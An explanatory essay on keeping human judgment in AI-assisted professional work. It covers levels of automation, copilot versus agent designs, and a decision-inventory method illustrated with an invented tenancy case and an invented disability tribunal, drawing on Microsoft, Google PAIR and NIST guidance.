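# Keeping human judgment in AI-assisted professional work: which decisions AI should inform and which people should make

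## What the copilot model is

The copilot model is a way of designing software for professional work in which an AI system prepares or proposes something, and a person reviews it, decides, and remains responsible for the result. Lawyers, doctors, programmers and accountants use such tools to search, draft, summarise or recommend. How much the person really decides varies greatly from tool to tool.

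Suppose a tenant stops paying rent because her boiler broke in November and the landlord never fixed it. The landlord asks a court to evict her, and a judge has to decide whether the broken boiler excused the missing rent. One tool finds forty earlier cases on withheld rent and marks the relevant passages. A second goes through those cases and the parties' papers, recommends refusing the eviction because the tenant could withhold part of the rent, and drafts the order. A third works out the same answer but issues the order itself, and no judge looks at it unless one of the parties complains.

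The search tool and the recommending tool *inform* the decision by supplying facts, analysis, options or a recommendation that the decider can examine and reject. The ruling tool *makes* the decision, because the outcome it sets takes effect unless someone later intervenes. A right of appeal does not turn the ruling into advice, because the software's output keeps the tenant in her home unless the landlord appeals and a judge reverses the order.

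Word processors contain the same distinction. *Automation*, a chapter of Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta's textbook on human-computer interaction (2025), describes the spell checker that highlights a doubtful word but doesn't change it until the writer acts. Autocorrect replaces the word, and the writer has to notice the change.

"Examine and reject" is a demanding test, though. The judge can read the cases and reject the recommended answer. But if the search tool fails to return a case, she can't examine or reject that omission, because she doesn't know the case exists. The tool still only informs her decision, since she decides the outcome, but it has determined which cases she considers.

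### Where the name comes from

*Introducing GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2021) announced a technical preview of an "AI pair programmer". In pair programming, two people share a screen, and one types while the other watches and comments. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, built the tool with OpenAI on a model named Codex. The tool used the code already on the screen to suggest the next lines or an entire function, and the programmer accepted the suggestion or kept typing.

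Programming was a forgiving field in which to start using copilots, because a programmer can reject a suggestion with a keystroke and can often test the code within minutes. A judge has no similar way to test whether an eviction order is right.

Microsoft extended the name to office work in March 2023. In *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft (2023) announced an assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams and told customers, "You decide what to keep, modify or discard." The company conceded in the same post that the assistant would sometimes be "usefully wrong" and promised prompts reminding users to review and fact-check the output with their own expertise. In September, in *Announcing Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft (2023) broadened the offer to a copilot for "any task", and in November it also gave the name to Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine.

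Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for Microsoft's foundational AI technologies, told a panel on the day of the September announcement that "the product being called Copilot is really intentional". She said it was great at working with people and "definitely not great at replacing you". The Verge covered the panel, and techyes' *Microsoft hopes people won't become 'over-reliant' on its AI assistant* reproduces the article. Bird wanted people to check that an email Copilot had drafted was what they meant to say, and the panellists pointed to the citations in Bing Chat as a way to verify its answers. They were also there to calm people about their jobs, six months after Microsoft had laid off a team dedicated to responsible AI. So the remark is good evidence of what the company intended the name to convey, but it doesn't show whether users would check their emails.

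The division of labour behind the name is much older than the product. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of thinking about people and computers, starts with J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis". Licklider wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares for a decision. He compared the computer to a colleague. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart described something closer to a set of instruments that a trained person controls. Microsoft's copilot draws on both ideas, since it interacts with the user like a colleague but, in the 2023 version, leaves the user in control.

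### Four stages and ten levels

Licklider's idea of the computer as a colleague and Engelbart's idea of it as an instrument are too imprecise for a designer to build from. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more exact model in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. As Hornbæk and colleagues describe it, the model divides the way a person handles information into four simple stages: sensing it, interpreting it and holding it in memory, deciding, and responding. A machine can take over each stage separately, by gathering information, analysing it, choosing among actions, or carrying out the chosen action, and it can do a lot of one and none of another.

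The degree of automation runs from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lays out all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a shortlist, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a set time. At level 7 it acts and reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only when asked, and at level 9 it determines whether the person is told. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person entirely. These levels fit the choosing stage best, and the table below applies them to that stage for the three tools in the tenancy case.

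| Stage | Search tool | Recommending tool | Ruling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Software finds the cases | Software finds the cases and extracts the facts from the papers | Software does the same |
| Analysing | Judge compares the cases | Software compares them; judge can redo the work | Software compares them |
| Choosing | Judge alone (level 1) | Software suggests one answer; judge accepts or refuses it (level 4) | Software picks the answer and reports it (level 7) |
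| Acting | Judge writes and issues the order | Software drafts; judge issues | Software issues |

The line between informing a decision and making one falls between levels 5 and 6, which differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a judge with two hundred files never opens a tenancy case. A level 5 system leaves the case waiting, while a level 6 system puts its own decision on the eviction into effect when the time limit expires. The interface may look almost identical at both levels, with a draft order, a button and the judge's name at the bottom.

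The line between analysing and choosing is subtler, because both produce text that a professional then reads, but it matters at least as much. Hornbæk and colleagues point out that a system which chooses must contain assumptions, explicit or not, about costs and values. An analysis of the tenancy cases might find that courts usually excuse a tenant when the heating has failed for a whole winter. To recommend refusing the eviction, a system must also weigh the harm of evicting a tenant who was in the right against the harm of making a landlord house one who was in the wrong. A developer may have set that weighting by picking a threshold, or it may have come from the training data without anyone choosing it. A judge who receives only the recommendation may not know that it depends on a weighting at all.

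A high level of automation can still be appropriate. The textbook's example is a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. A warning that recommends a manoeuvre is at level 4, and the pilot can ignore it. A system that takes the controls when the pilot fails to act is somewhere from level 5 to 8, and few passengers would want it to wait for the pilot's approval. Designers who follow the framework first consider how a given level affects the person's performance, then how reliable the machine is and how harmful a bad outcome would be. The lack of time that justifies automatic control in the cockpit is seldom a reason to use it in an eviction hearing, since the court usually has more than a few seconds to decide.

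One weakness of the model is that legal work doesn't proceed in order from gathering to analysing to choosing. The facts worth collecting about the boiler depend on which rule applies, but the judge may not see which rule applies until she knows the facts, so gathering them already involves some judgment. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has argued for decades that software should stay a tool, has a more basic objection. According to Tong, he argues that a scale of this kind treats automation and human control as a trade-off, when they are separate dimensions and good design can have plenty of both. A digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and image stabilisation but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

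Shneiderman's point is persuasive for the early stages. A legal search engine can automate much of the work while the judge chooses the court, dates and search terms, and she probably has more control over her research than she had in a library. The point helps less at the choosing stage. For any given order, either the judge or the software determines the outcome, and more on-screen controls don't change which one does.

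### What "human in the loop" leaves out

A design that involves a person at some point is usually called "human in the loop", but that label could cover very different versions of the tenancy system. The judge might read the cases and write the order herself, sign an order that the software drafted, or have 48 hours to object before the order goes out. The label could even be stretched to cover a system that issues the orders and sends her a list at the end of the month. These versions run from level 1 to level 7, and the tenant has good reason to care which one the court uses.

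The phrase also doesn't specify where in the work the person comes in. If software builds a judge's case file and leaves out the letter in which the landlord promised to fix the boiler by Christmas, she will decide on incomplete evidence, even if she weighs every argument and writes every word of the ruling herself. She is fully in control of the choosing, but nothing at that stage will alert her, because the error happened two stages earlier and the file looks complete. A useful description of a copilot therefore has to give, for each stage, what the software does, what the person does, and what happens if the person does nothing.

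The copilot design gives a person control, but she may not use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. *Nominal review* is human sign-off in which the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the result. Both can leave a signature under an unaltered draft, but a person with automation bias could have changed the draft, whereas a nominal reviewer never had a real chance to.

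### From chat assistants to agents

The copilot of 2023 was a chat assistant. It stopped after each answer, which gave the user an obvious moment to check it. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, using other programs along the way, without a new instruction from the user before each step, so the user no longer has that obvious moment to check.

Bird, by now Microsoft's Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI, discussed human review in *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI. She said that users of a chat system can review each response and judge whether to trust it, and that many AI systems now in production still depend on that check. Agents are attractive because they don't depend on it, and having people check every output "would defeat the point with automation", she said.

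Bird thinks people stay accountable while control moves to other places. Developers test the agent before release to confirm that it works as intended on long tasks. Automated checks look for signs that it has strayed from its task, and the platform adds guardrails and monitoring for abuse. When the agent reaches a particularly high-stakes step, it asks the user or a system administrator for approval. Bird also worries that people who get too much information will ignore it, as they often do when they click through cookie notices.

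On the ten-level scale, the agent's ordinary steps run at level 7 or above, and steps that somebody flagged in advance drop back to level 5. The result then depends almost entirely on which steps were flagged. Suppose a court's agent is preparing the tenancy case for a hearing. It collects the papers, picks the precedents for the bundle, writes to the landlord for his repair records and books a date. None of these steps looks high-stakes, so a designer might understandably flag none of them. But the tenant's lawyer may be unavailable on the date the agent booked, and the letter to the landlord may have asked for the wrong months. Microsoft has its own criteria for what to delegate, but no general list will include a step as specific as requesting a landlord's repair records.

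Microsoft's products now cover most of the scale. In June 2026 Microsoft announced Autopilots, a category of always-on agents that work autonomously, have their own identity and act on the user's behalf (*Introducing Microsoft Scout*, 2026). One of these agents, Scout, schedules meetings, prepares materials and flags stalled decisions, and it continues after the user has turned to something else, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* (2026). In September Microsoft moved Scout into the Copilot package and renamed it Autopilot, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft abandons personal AI chatbot race with Copilot reboot* (2026) reported. Companies were paying for more than 30 million Copilot subscriptions at the end of June.

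The new name is odd given how Microsoft introduced the old one. Microsoft Design's *Behind the Design: Meet Copilot* had presented large language models as a move "from AI on autopilot to AI as copilot". "Autopilot" there meant the background prediction behind news feeds and email autocomplete, not an agent that books meetings. Still, a buyer can no longer tell from the name Copilot whether the product follows the copilot model, because only some of its functions do.

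Scout has controls. According to Help Net Security, an agent reaches only the resources that the organisation approves, and data protection rules apply before it sends or writes anything. Sensitive actions can require a person's sign-off, but the organisation has to decide which ones do. Each agent also has its own entry in the company's directory, so its actions can be traced to it. That would help an investigator find out which agent wrote the letter to the landlord, but it wouldn't identify the person who, under the copilot model, has to answer for it.

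Much of this argument took place in 1997, in a debate that Hornbæk and colleagues recount. Pattie Maes defended software agents that, much like Scout, learn a user's habits, act without a prompt and persist from one session to the next. Shneiderman replied that people need to be able to predict what the software will do and feel in charge of it, and that nobody should confuse human responsibilities with those of machines. Both eventually agreed that users should be able to manipulate their agents directly, though this is easier to agree on when the user is at the keyboard than when the agent is working overnight.

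The copilot model also assumes that the user knows an agent is at work. Microsoft's description of the new Copilot, published in IT-Online's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026), distinguishes Chat, which keeps the user "in the loop on every turn", from Cowork, which takes a task the user has defined and returns a finished result, such as a customer briefing or a financial close package. For now the user picks between them, but Microsoft says that Copilot will soon route each request to whichever mode suits the job. A lawyer who types "get the tenancy file ready for Tuesday" might then receive either a draft to go through line by line or a completed bundle, and the routing would determine how many of the choices made in preparing the file she sees.

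## Mapping the intended outcomes and the decisions that lead to them

To decide which of a copilot's choices a professional should see, a designer first needs a list of them. It's better to start this list from the *intended outcome*, the change in the world that the work should bring about, than from the product's functions (transcribing, summarising, drafting), because one function can contain several choices. For example, a summary of a disabled man's medical file is an output, produced so that he receives the money he is legally entitled to, which is the intended outcome.

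The mapping then goes in this order:

1. State the intended outcome for everyone the work affects, including people who never touch the tool.
2. Trace the workflow back from that outcome.
3. List each decision on the way.
4. For each decision, record whom it affects, what an error does, whether anyone can check the answer, and who answers for it.
5. Write down what would count as failure, and what the team will do about it.

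The third and fourth steps produce a *decision inventory*. The sequence combines parts of three published methods, from Google, Microsoft and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three cover AI systems in general, so a team building a copilot has to adapt them. According to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), developer teams often struggle to start this kind of assessment and need guidance throughout.

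In an invented example, a tribunal hears appeals from people denied disability benefits by a government agency, and it plans to buy an AI copilot for its judges. One appellant is a former roofer with a damaged spine. Under the tribunal's rules, he qualifies if he can't walk 50 metres on most days.

### The outcome for everyone affected

Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) begins the chapter on defining success in its *People + AI Guidebook* with the user's problem. Its main example is a fitness app called RUN, whose user might want more variety so that she doesn't get bored and quit. Starting there is nearly enough for a fitness app, because the user is also the person who might get bored.

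In the tribunal, the judge uses the tool, and the roofer goes without money if it fails. A team that interviewed only judges would learn that the files are too long and would probably build a tool to shorten them. Google PAIR tells teams to consider the effects on other people, but mostly as a check on a measure of success or on a product already in use.

Microsoft's method includes those people from the start. For each intended use, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (Microsoft, 2022) has the team describe who will use the system, for what task, and where, then list the stakeholders and the possible benefits and harms to each. The companion *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (Microsoft, 2022) offers ten prompts for finding stakeholders. These stakeholders include decision subjects (Microsoft's term for the people about whom the system makes predictions or recommendations)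 and others who have a stake through them, such as family members.

The guide's worked example is a fictional system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. One team member suggests listing patients as the end users, but a colleague objects that staff operate the system, so the team lists patients as decision subjects instead. The team then separates emergency patients from scheduled ones, because predictions for emergencies may be less accurate and the staff handling them may be more stressed. A tribunal might similarly separate appellants who have a lawyer from those who don't, since a lawyer is more likely to notice that a summary has left something out.

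The tribunal's statement might be that the benefit goes to everyone who qualifies and no one else, and arrives soon enough for them to live on it. Everyone who appeals gets a hearing from somebody they could persuade, and reasons they can follow and challenge. The statement doesn't mention software, so it leaves open whether software is the right way to achieve these outcomes.

The team then has to connect the tool to that statement. Microsoft calls this fitness for purpose, which its *Responsible AI Standard v2* (2022) defines as AI systems providing "valid solutions for the problems they are designed to solve". In the guide, Microsoft asks how people solve the problem now, why the system would do better, what evidence would show it, and what the output is supposed to represent. A picture of a smile, for example, doesn't realistically represent an emotion, because emotions are internal.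 The same objection would apply to a vendor who offered the tribunal a "credibility score" based on pauses in the roofer's voice, because the pauses could come from pain or nerves as easily as from lying.

These forms are four years old. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a re-engineered Standard, under which teams must first "know" the technology by identifying the capabilities and uses that call for extra scrutiny. Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page offers an impact assessment guide and template to other organisations. *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* is a copy completed by Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand public agency, for GovGPT, a chatbot it planned to pilot on its own website.

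### When part of the outcome is that a person decided

For some of the tribunal's work, only the result matters. If an appellant has a month from the refusal letter to lodge his appeal, nobody loses anything when software calculates the deadline, as long as the date is correct.

A hearing is different because the roofer wants both the right answer and a chance to explain his bad days to somebody who might change her mind. Informed consent is similar. If software predicted with perfect accuracy that a patient would agree to an operation and ticked the box for her, the surgeon would perform the operation she would have chosen, but she wouldn't have consented to it. A reasoned ruling is another example, at least if the reasons are supposed to be the ones the judge acted on.

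A team can tell these outcomes apart by asking whether anyone would lose something if AI, instead of a person, produced the same result. The team has to name the person and the loss. That stops a profession from claiming that everything it does needs a human, since it's hard to name anyone who loses something when AI calculates a filing date instead of a clerk.

Google PAIR makes a similar point about favours, which people prefer to do themselves because giving up their own time and energy is part of the favour. But Google PAIR presents this as the user's preference, and in the tribunal the claim belongs to the roofer. The judge, who is the user there, may have two hundred files and be quite happy to hand some over.

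People disagree about whether a human ruling has value in itself, but the map should record the claim that it does wherever that claim appears in a law or professional rule, or the people affected make it. Otherwise, later tests won't show when that value has been lost. For example, a team that had written down only "correct decisions, quickly" would count a system as a complete success if it matched the judges' results and ruled faster, even if it held no hearings.

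### Tracing the work back

Google PAIR recommends mapping how people do a job now before choosing which parts to automate or assist. It suggests asking them what they would teach a new colleague first and what duties they would give a human assistant. These questions help reveal what a written procedure leaves out. The tribunal's procedure might read "clerk prepares file", but the clerk might teach a newcomer to put the family doctor's letter on top and to follow up with the hospital when a scan is missing. Both are decisions, and either could change the result of an appeal.

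Working backwards from the outcome tends to uncover more of the decisions behind it than following the work from the arrival of the papers to the ruling, as interviews like these usually do. For the roofer to get his money, a judge has to find that he can't walk 50 metres on most days, and to find that, she has to believe him or a doctor. The doctor's evidence has to be in the file, so somebody has to have asked for it, and asked the right question. A doctor who was asked only "can he walk 50 metres?" may have answered "yes", thinking of the day she saw him.

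The tool plays no part in that last decision. If many wrong refusals begin there, a better form for doctors would help appellants more than any summariser would. Google PAIR cautions that a simple rule often works as well as AI, and NIST suggests that organisations consider non-AI solutions during mapping. A team that starts from its product's features is unlikely to think of improving the form, because the form isn't part of the product.

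NIST covers the same ground from the organisation's side. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the management of AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under Map, an organisation does roughly this:

- It sets out the context, including the system's purpose, its users, the laws that apply and how much risk the organisation will accept.
- It classifies the system, and documents the limits of what the system knows and how people will use and oversee its output.
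- It compares expected benefits with expected costs, including the non-monetary costs of errors, and defines how human oversight will work.
- It examines the risks of every component, including software and data from other companies.
- It estimates how likely and how large each effect on people is, and arranges to keep hearing from those affected.

At the end, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. NIST says this work is needed because the people in charge of one part of an AI system often can't see the other parts. At the tribunal, the judges know what decides an appeal but not how the software picks passages for a summary. The supplier understands the software but may never have sat through an appeal.

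The framework is voluntary, and NIST says that its actions aren't a checklist and aren't necessarily in order. It's also under revision. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now notes at the top that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision may remove the Map function's line about demographic diversity among the people who establish the context, but the parts on purpose, error and oversight don't depend on that line.

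### The decision inventory

Microsoft's template comes closest to an inventory of decisions. The team filling it in names who will use the system's output to make decisions and whom those decisions are about. The team also picks one of five descriptions of the human role. At one end, people only troubleshoot when the system raises an alert. In the last two, the system either goes ahead unless a reviewer intervenes (roughly level 6 of the ten-level scale) or waits until a person approves (roughly level 5).

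The weakness is that the team ticks one box for each intended use. If the tribunal enters "help judges prepare and decide appeals" as one use, it gets one box, even though the software might file transcripts without anyone's approval but wait for a judge's approval before issuing a ruling. In the guide, Microsoft does tell teams to separate uses with different tasks or purposes, because such uses are likely to cause different harms. An inventory goes further and gives every decision its own row, as in this one for the tribunal.

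| Decision | Who bears an error | What an error does | Can anyone check the answer? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which words go into the transcript | Appellant | "I can't get to the shop" becomes "I can get to the shop" | Yes, against the recording | Clerk |
| What the file summary includes | Appellant | Judge never learns about the bad days | Partly: what is missing shows up only in the full file | Unsettled: judge, tribunal or supplier |
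| When and how to hold the hearing | Appellant, witnesses | A man who can't sit for an hour gives poor evidence, or doesn't come | Partly: dates, yes; whether a telephone hearing is good enough, no | Listing officer |
| Which rules and past rulings apply | Appellant, agency, later appellants | Judge applies a test that has since changed | Mostly, against published law | Judge |
| Whether to ask for more medical evidence | Appellant, others in the queue | Judge relies on an old scan, or everyone waits months for a report that adds nothing | No agreed answer beforehand | Judge |
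| Whether to believe the appellant | Appellant, agency | An honest man loses, or an invented story succeeds | Rarely: no record of his pain exists | Judge |
| Whether he is entitled | Appellant, his household, taxpayers | Someone who qualifies goes without, or someone who doesn't gets paid | Partly: a higher court can correct the law, but judges differ on facts | Judge |
| What reasons to give | Appellant, agency, higher court | He can't tell why he lost or whether to appeal | Partly: against the evidence, but only the judge knows if they were hers | Judge |

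The column on checking uses another of the template's scales, which separates simple tasks from complex ones. Microsoft calls a task simple when people could easily agree on the right answer and spot the system's mistakes, as with spelling. A task is complex when people would struggle to agree and there may be no clearly wrong answer. Microsoft's example is generating prose from a prompt. A file summary is complex by that standard, although most offices would think of it as clerical work.

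The summary is also the only row where it isn't settled who is responsible. Before the tool, the judge read the file and was responsible for anything she missed. Now the supplier decides how the software selects passages, the tribunal buys it, and the judge relies on it. If the summary omits the bad days, each can blame one of the others. Responsibility is much easier to settle before the tribunal signs the contract than after the roofer has lost his appeal.

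Any decision can be divided into smaller ones, but an inventory with four hundred rows would be too long to be useful. A team can reasonably stop dividing a decision when its parts would get the same entries in every column. Choosing the date of a hearing and choosing its length can share a row if the same officer is responsible for both and an error hurts the same people in the same way. The choice to hold the hearing by telephone may need its own row, because dates are easy to check but the fairness of a telephone hearing is not. The later criteria for what software may do with each row depend on these entries.

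### Writing down failure in advance

Google PAIR's *User Needs + Defining Success* worksheet has a fill-in-the-blank sentence for the last step, in which the team states what action it will take if a measure for a specific feature goes above or below a threshold. Google PAIR completes the sentence for the fitness app in the guidebook's chapter. If users reject more than 20% of the suggested playlists and routes, the team should check its model. If more than 60% of the people who download the app never use it, the team should revisit its marketing.

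The ending is the useful part because it commits the team to an action. Most teams have measures, and many have targets, but a team that has written down what it will do at 20% will find it harder to explain away 23%. The team then uses the worksheet to test each draft sentence, asking whether the measure is meaningful for all users, whether it could harm some of them, and whether it reflects what success means on day 1 and on day 1,000.

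The fitness app's 20% rule wouldn't transfer well to the tribunal, though. A runner knows when she dislikes a route, so her rejections say something about the routes. A judge can't reject an omission she doesn't know about, so her rejection rate could be close to zero even if the summaries were poor. The tribunal needs a measure that doesn't depend on the user noticing the fault, such as this one:

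> A second judge will read the full files for 100 sampled appeals. If that judge finds that the summary omitted evidence on a disputed point in more than 2 of them, we will withdraw the summaries and give judges the files.

The threshold of 2 is invented. To justify a real one, a tribunal would need to know how often judges overlook such evidence when they read the files themselves, which is why Microsoft's question about how people currently solve the problem matters. If judges overlook it in 6 appeals out of 100, a threshold of 2 could reject a tool that is better than they are, and if they overlook it in only 1, the same threshold could accept a tool that is worse.

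The human part of the outcome also needs a failure sentence, which will probably look different. For example, this one has a threshold of a single case: "If a judge signs a ruling without having heard or read the appellant's own account, we will set the ruling aside."

### When a proxy replaces the outcome

Nobody can directly measure whether people who qualify get the benefit, because if the tribunal already knew who qualified, it wouldn't need hearings. So managers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that they hope rises and falls with the outcome. Cases closed per day is an obvious proxy because the tribunal's computers already count it.

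Google PAIR suggests asking what would happen to users, the people around them and society if the system achieved its measure perfectly. A tribunal that closed as many cases as possible would stop asking for medical reports, because they take months, and would cut hearings short. It would have no reason to prefer the right decision, because a refusal closes a case as well as an award does. If a higher court sent a bad ruling back, the tribunal could count the same case as closed twice.

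Speed still belongs on the map. The roofer has no income while he waits, and even a perfect ruling in two years would come too late for this month's rent. But speed should not replace everything else in the statement. In its guide, Microsoft warns against the related mistake of building a system on the premise that it will make a process more efficient, without evidence that it does or that it solves the original problem.

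A proxy that seems closer to correctness, such as the share of rulings that a higher court reverses, can also fail, because the higher court sees only the rulings that people appeal. If a drafting tool produced reasons so confusing that losing parties didn't appeal, reversals would fall and the tribunal would appear to have improved.

A proxy can also enter through the training data, where managers are less likely to see it. In Microsoft's hospital case, the hospital wanted to know what patients needed, but the system learns from how long past patients stayed. Patients with low incomes may have left early because they couldn't afford to stay, so the system may predict short stays for people with severe needs. A tribunal that trained a tool on its old rulings would run the same risk if people without lawyers had often lost appeals that they should have won.

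### When a summary contains a decision

On page 212 of a 300-page file, a physiotherapist has written that the roofer can walk 50 metres on good days, perhaps two a week. The summary reads: "Appellant can walk 50 metres (physiotherapist, p. 212)." The citation is correct, but the summary leaves out how rarely he can walk that far. The judge applies the right rule to the facts in front of her and refuses the benefit.

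On paper, she made the decision and the software only informed it. But the rule depends on "most days", and the software left out the words about days. An inventory with a single row called "summarise the file" wouldn't have revealed the problem, because that row covers several choices: which points are in dispute, which passages bear on them, which qualifications to keep, and which of two conflicting accounts comes first. A team can find these choices by going through a finished summary with a judge who has read the whole file and asking at each sentence what else could have gone there.

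Two measures from Google PAIR's chapter help describe the remaining choice. *Precision* is the share of selected items that are relevant. *Recall* is the share of relevant items that are selected. Suppose 20 passages in the roofer's file matter to his appeal. A short summary that uses 12 passages, all relevant, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. A long one that uses 40 passages, 19 of them relevant, has a precision of 47.5% and a recall of 95%.

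A judge who tried both summaries might well prefer the short one, because the 21 irrelevant passages in the long one would waste her time and she wouldn't notice that the short one leaves out 8 relevant passages. In the Google PAIR worksheet, the team writes down which measure it favours, what benefit it expects, and how the choice could harm users. In an appeal, low recall mainly harms the appellant. If the tribunal accepts the supplier's default summary length, the supplier will have decided how much of the appellant's evidence the judge is likely to see.

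## Sorting the decisions: what AI may do, prepare or leave alone

Someone has to settle how much of the work the software does for each decision in the tribunal's inventory. Microsoft and Google have both published tests for this. The two tests lead to the same result for most office work, but they can lead to opposite results for repetitive tasks with grave consequences, which are common in a tribunal.

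### Microsoft's four criteria

In Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool for your work*, a support page for customers, the user divides a job into small tasks and considers four properties of each:

- Repeatability is whether the task follows the same pattern every time. A weekly status report does, and a strategy for closing a deal doesn't.
- Impact is what happens if the output is wrong. A mistake in meeting notes usually matters less than one in a budget approval.
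- Error detectability is how easily a person can spot and correct a mistake. Anyone can compare a figure with its source, but a wrong formula in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed.
- Time sensitivity is how much speed matters.

The user then chooses one of three ways to divide the task. Software can do it and a person can review the result, or a person can lead while Copilot organises material or suggests options. The third option is to leave the task entirely to a person, which Microsoft recommends for final approvals and for settling unclear goals.

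"Automate with human review" covers two arrangements. For a status report, a person reviews the draft before sharing it. But Microsoft has agents send routine reminders while people "monitor outcomes as needed", which is closer to level 7 of the ten-level scale than to level 5. A team that adopts the label should write down which arrangement it means.

Microsoft's companion page, *Decide which tasks in your decision brief Copilot should handle*, applies the test to a briefing for senior leaders on whether to continue a pilot project with mixed results. Copilot gathers the notes, drafts an outline and summarises the background, and a person reviews all of it. A person leads on the recommendation with Copilot's support, confirms the dates, budget and assumptions, and approves the final brief.

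The test doesn't assign work to AI just because it is dull and mechanical. Microsoft leaves confirming dates and budget figures to people because a mistake can do a lot of damage and somebody has to check them against a trusted source.

Microsoft doesn't rank or weight its four criteria, or explain how to combine them when they conflict. It only advises delegating less if any of them is unclear. Error detectability should probably count most, because the success of "automate with human review" depends on how likely the reviewer is to find the mistake.

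That chance depends on the reviewer as well as the task. Microsoft rightly uses summaries as an example both of easy checking, when someone scans one against known facts, and of hidden error, when a research summary contains inaccurate analysis. A manager who ran the pilot project already knows the facts and will notice a strange sentence in the summary. A judge opening the roofer's file for the first time doesn't know them, and reading all 300 pages to learn them would leave her with little need for a summary.

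Urgency can also be a reason either to keep a task with people or to give it to a machine. Microsoft suggests keeping a task human-led if it is too urgent for anyone to review the output. In the cockpit, a lack of time was the reason to let the machine act. The choice depends on whether a person could do the job in the time available. A pilot may not react fast enough to avoid hitting the ground, but a clerk can phone an appellant whose hearing was cancelled this morning.

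Microsoft also offers prompts for asking Copilot to rate a task on the four criteria. These may help a team list its tasks, but they're a poor way to judge error detectability, because somebody still has to check Copilot's estimate of how easily people would notice its mistakes.

### Google's test, and where the two conflict

Google PAIR offers two options, compared with Microsoft's three. AI can automate a task or augment the person doing it. Google PAIR favours automation when a task is boring, repetitive, awkward or dangerous, when people lack the knowledge or ability to do it, and ideally when those who do it now agree on the correct way. It favours augmentation when people enjoy the task, when they must take personal responsibility for the outcome, when the stakes are high, when their preferences are hard to put into words, or when they disagree about the correct way. Even when a task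 is automated, users should almost always be able to preview, edit or undo the result.

The four criteria omit the point about agreement, which Microsoft's impact assessment template also covers. Two judges who hear the roofer describe his bad days may reasonably disagree about whether to believe him, and software that gives a single answer favors one reasonable view over another.

Google PAIR's example of a dangerous task shows that the tests can give opposite answers. Google PAIR points out that it is unwise to check a building for a gas leak with your nose when you could use a sensor. Under Microsoft's criteria, the task is repeatable, but its high impact and hidden errors both favor having a person lead it, which here means checking by smell. A missed leak could kill someone, and a broken sensor that gives no alarm looks the same as a working sensor in a safe building.

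Google PAIR reaches the sensible answer, but its test contains the same conflict. It lists "dangerous" and "repetitive" as reasons to automate, and "the stakes of the situation are high" as a reason not to. Gas detection should be automated because a sensor detects gas far better than a nose does. None of Microsoft's four criteria compares the machine's accuracy with the person's. Google PAIR comes closer, since it recommends automation where a machine is much better suited to the job.

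The tests also conflict when people can't do the task themselves. Suppose an appellant speaks a language that nobody else in the hearing room understands. Google PAIR's list would favour automatic translation because the staff can't translate. Microsoft's criteria would count against it because nobody in the room could detect a mistranslation. Following Microsoft's criteria is safer here, at least if the tribunal can find an interpreter.

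A more common example for the tribunal is checking whether appeals arrived on time. The task is dull and follows one rule, and the tribunal might do it thousands of times a year. But the roofer could lose his income without a hearing if someone wrongly marks his appeal as late.

One solution is to split the work according to whether the appeal is on time. Software calculates every deadline and accepts the appeals that met it. When it flags an appeal as late, a clerk checks the date and asks the appellant for an explanation, since there may be a good reason, such as a month in hospital. If the software accepts a late appeal by mistake, the tribunal holds a hearing it could have refused. The clerk may catch the opposite mistake, an on-time appeal flagged as late, before the appellant loses anything.

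This division favors appellants, because the software's errors benefit them and harm the agency. A team should be able to explain why one kind of error is worse than the other before building that preference into the product.

### When the answer is not to build it

Both tests mostly sort tasks where AI output would be worth having. Sometimes it wouldn't be, and then it is right to leave the AI function out.

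Microsoft did this with a function it was already selling. Its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, published in June 2022, announced that the company's Face service would stop inferring people's emotional states and attributes such as gender, age and hair from their faces. From 21 June 2022, new customers couldn't get these features, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

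Microsoft objected to emotion inference because it raised privacy concerns, because emotions have no agreed definition, and because the link between expression and feeling does not hold across uses, regions and groups of people. It also feared that customers could use predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

Better software might reduce some of those problems, but human review wouldn't. A smile doesn't prove that a person is happy, and a reviewer can't check the software's reading of someone's feelings the way a clerk can check a transcript against the recording. People also tend to treat a machine they don't understand as an oracle, as Sarah Bird warned on Pioneers of AI.

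The four criteria alone wouldn't have ruled out the function. The tribunal's imaginary vendor, who offers a "credibility score" based on pauses in the roofer's voice, could concede that errors are serious and hard to detect and still conclude that the task should be "human-led with AI support". The judge would then see a score next to the roofer's name and a reminder to use her own judgment. If the score has no connection with honesty, she would do best to ignore it, because any weight she gives it moves her away from the evidence.

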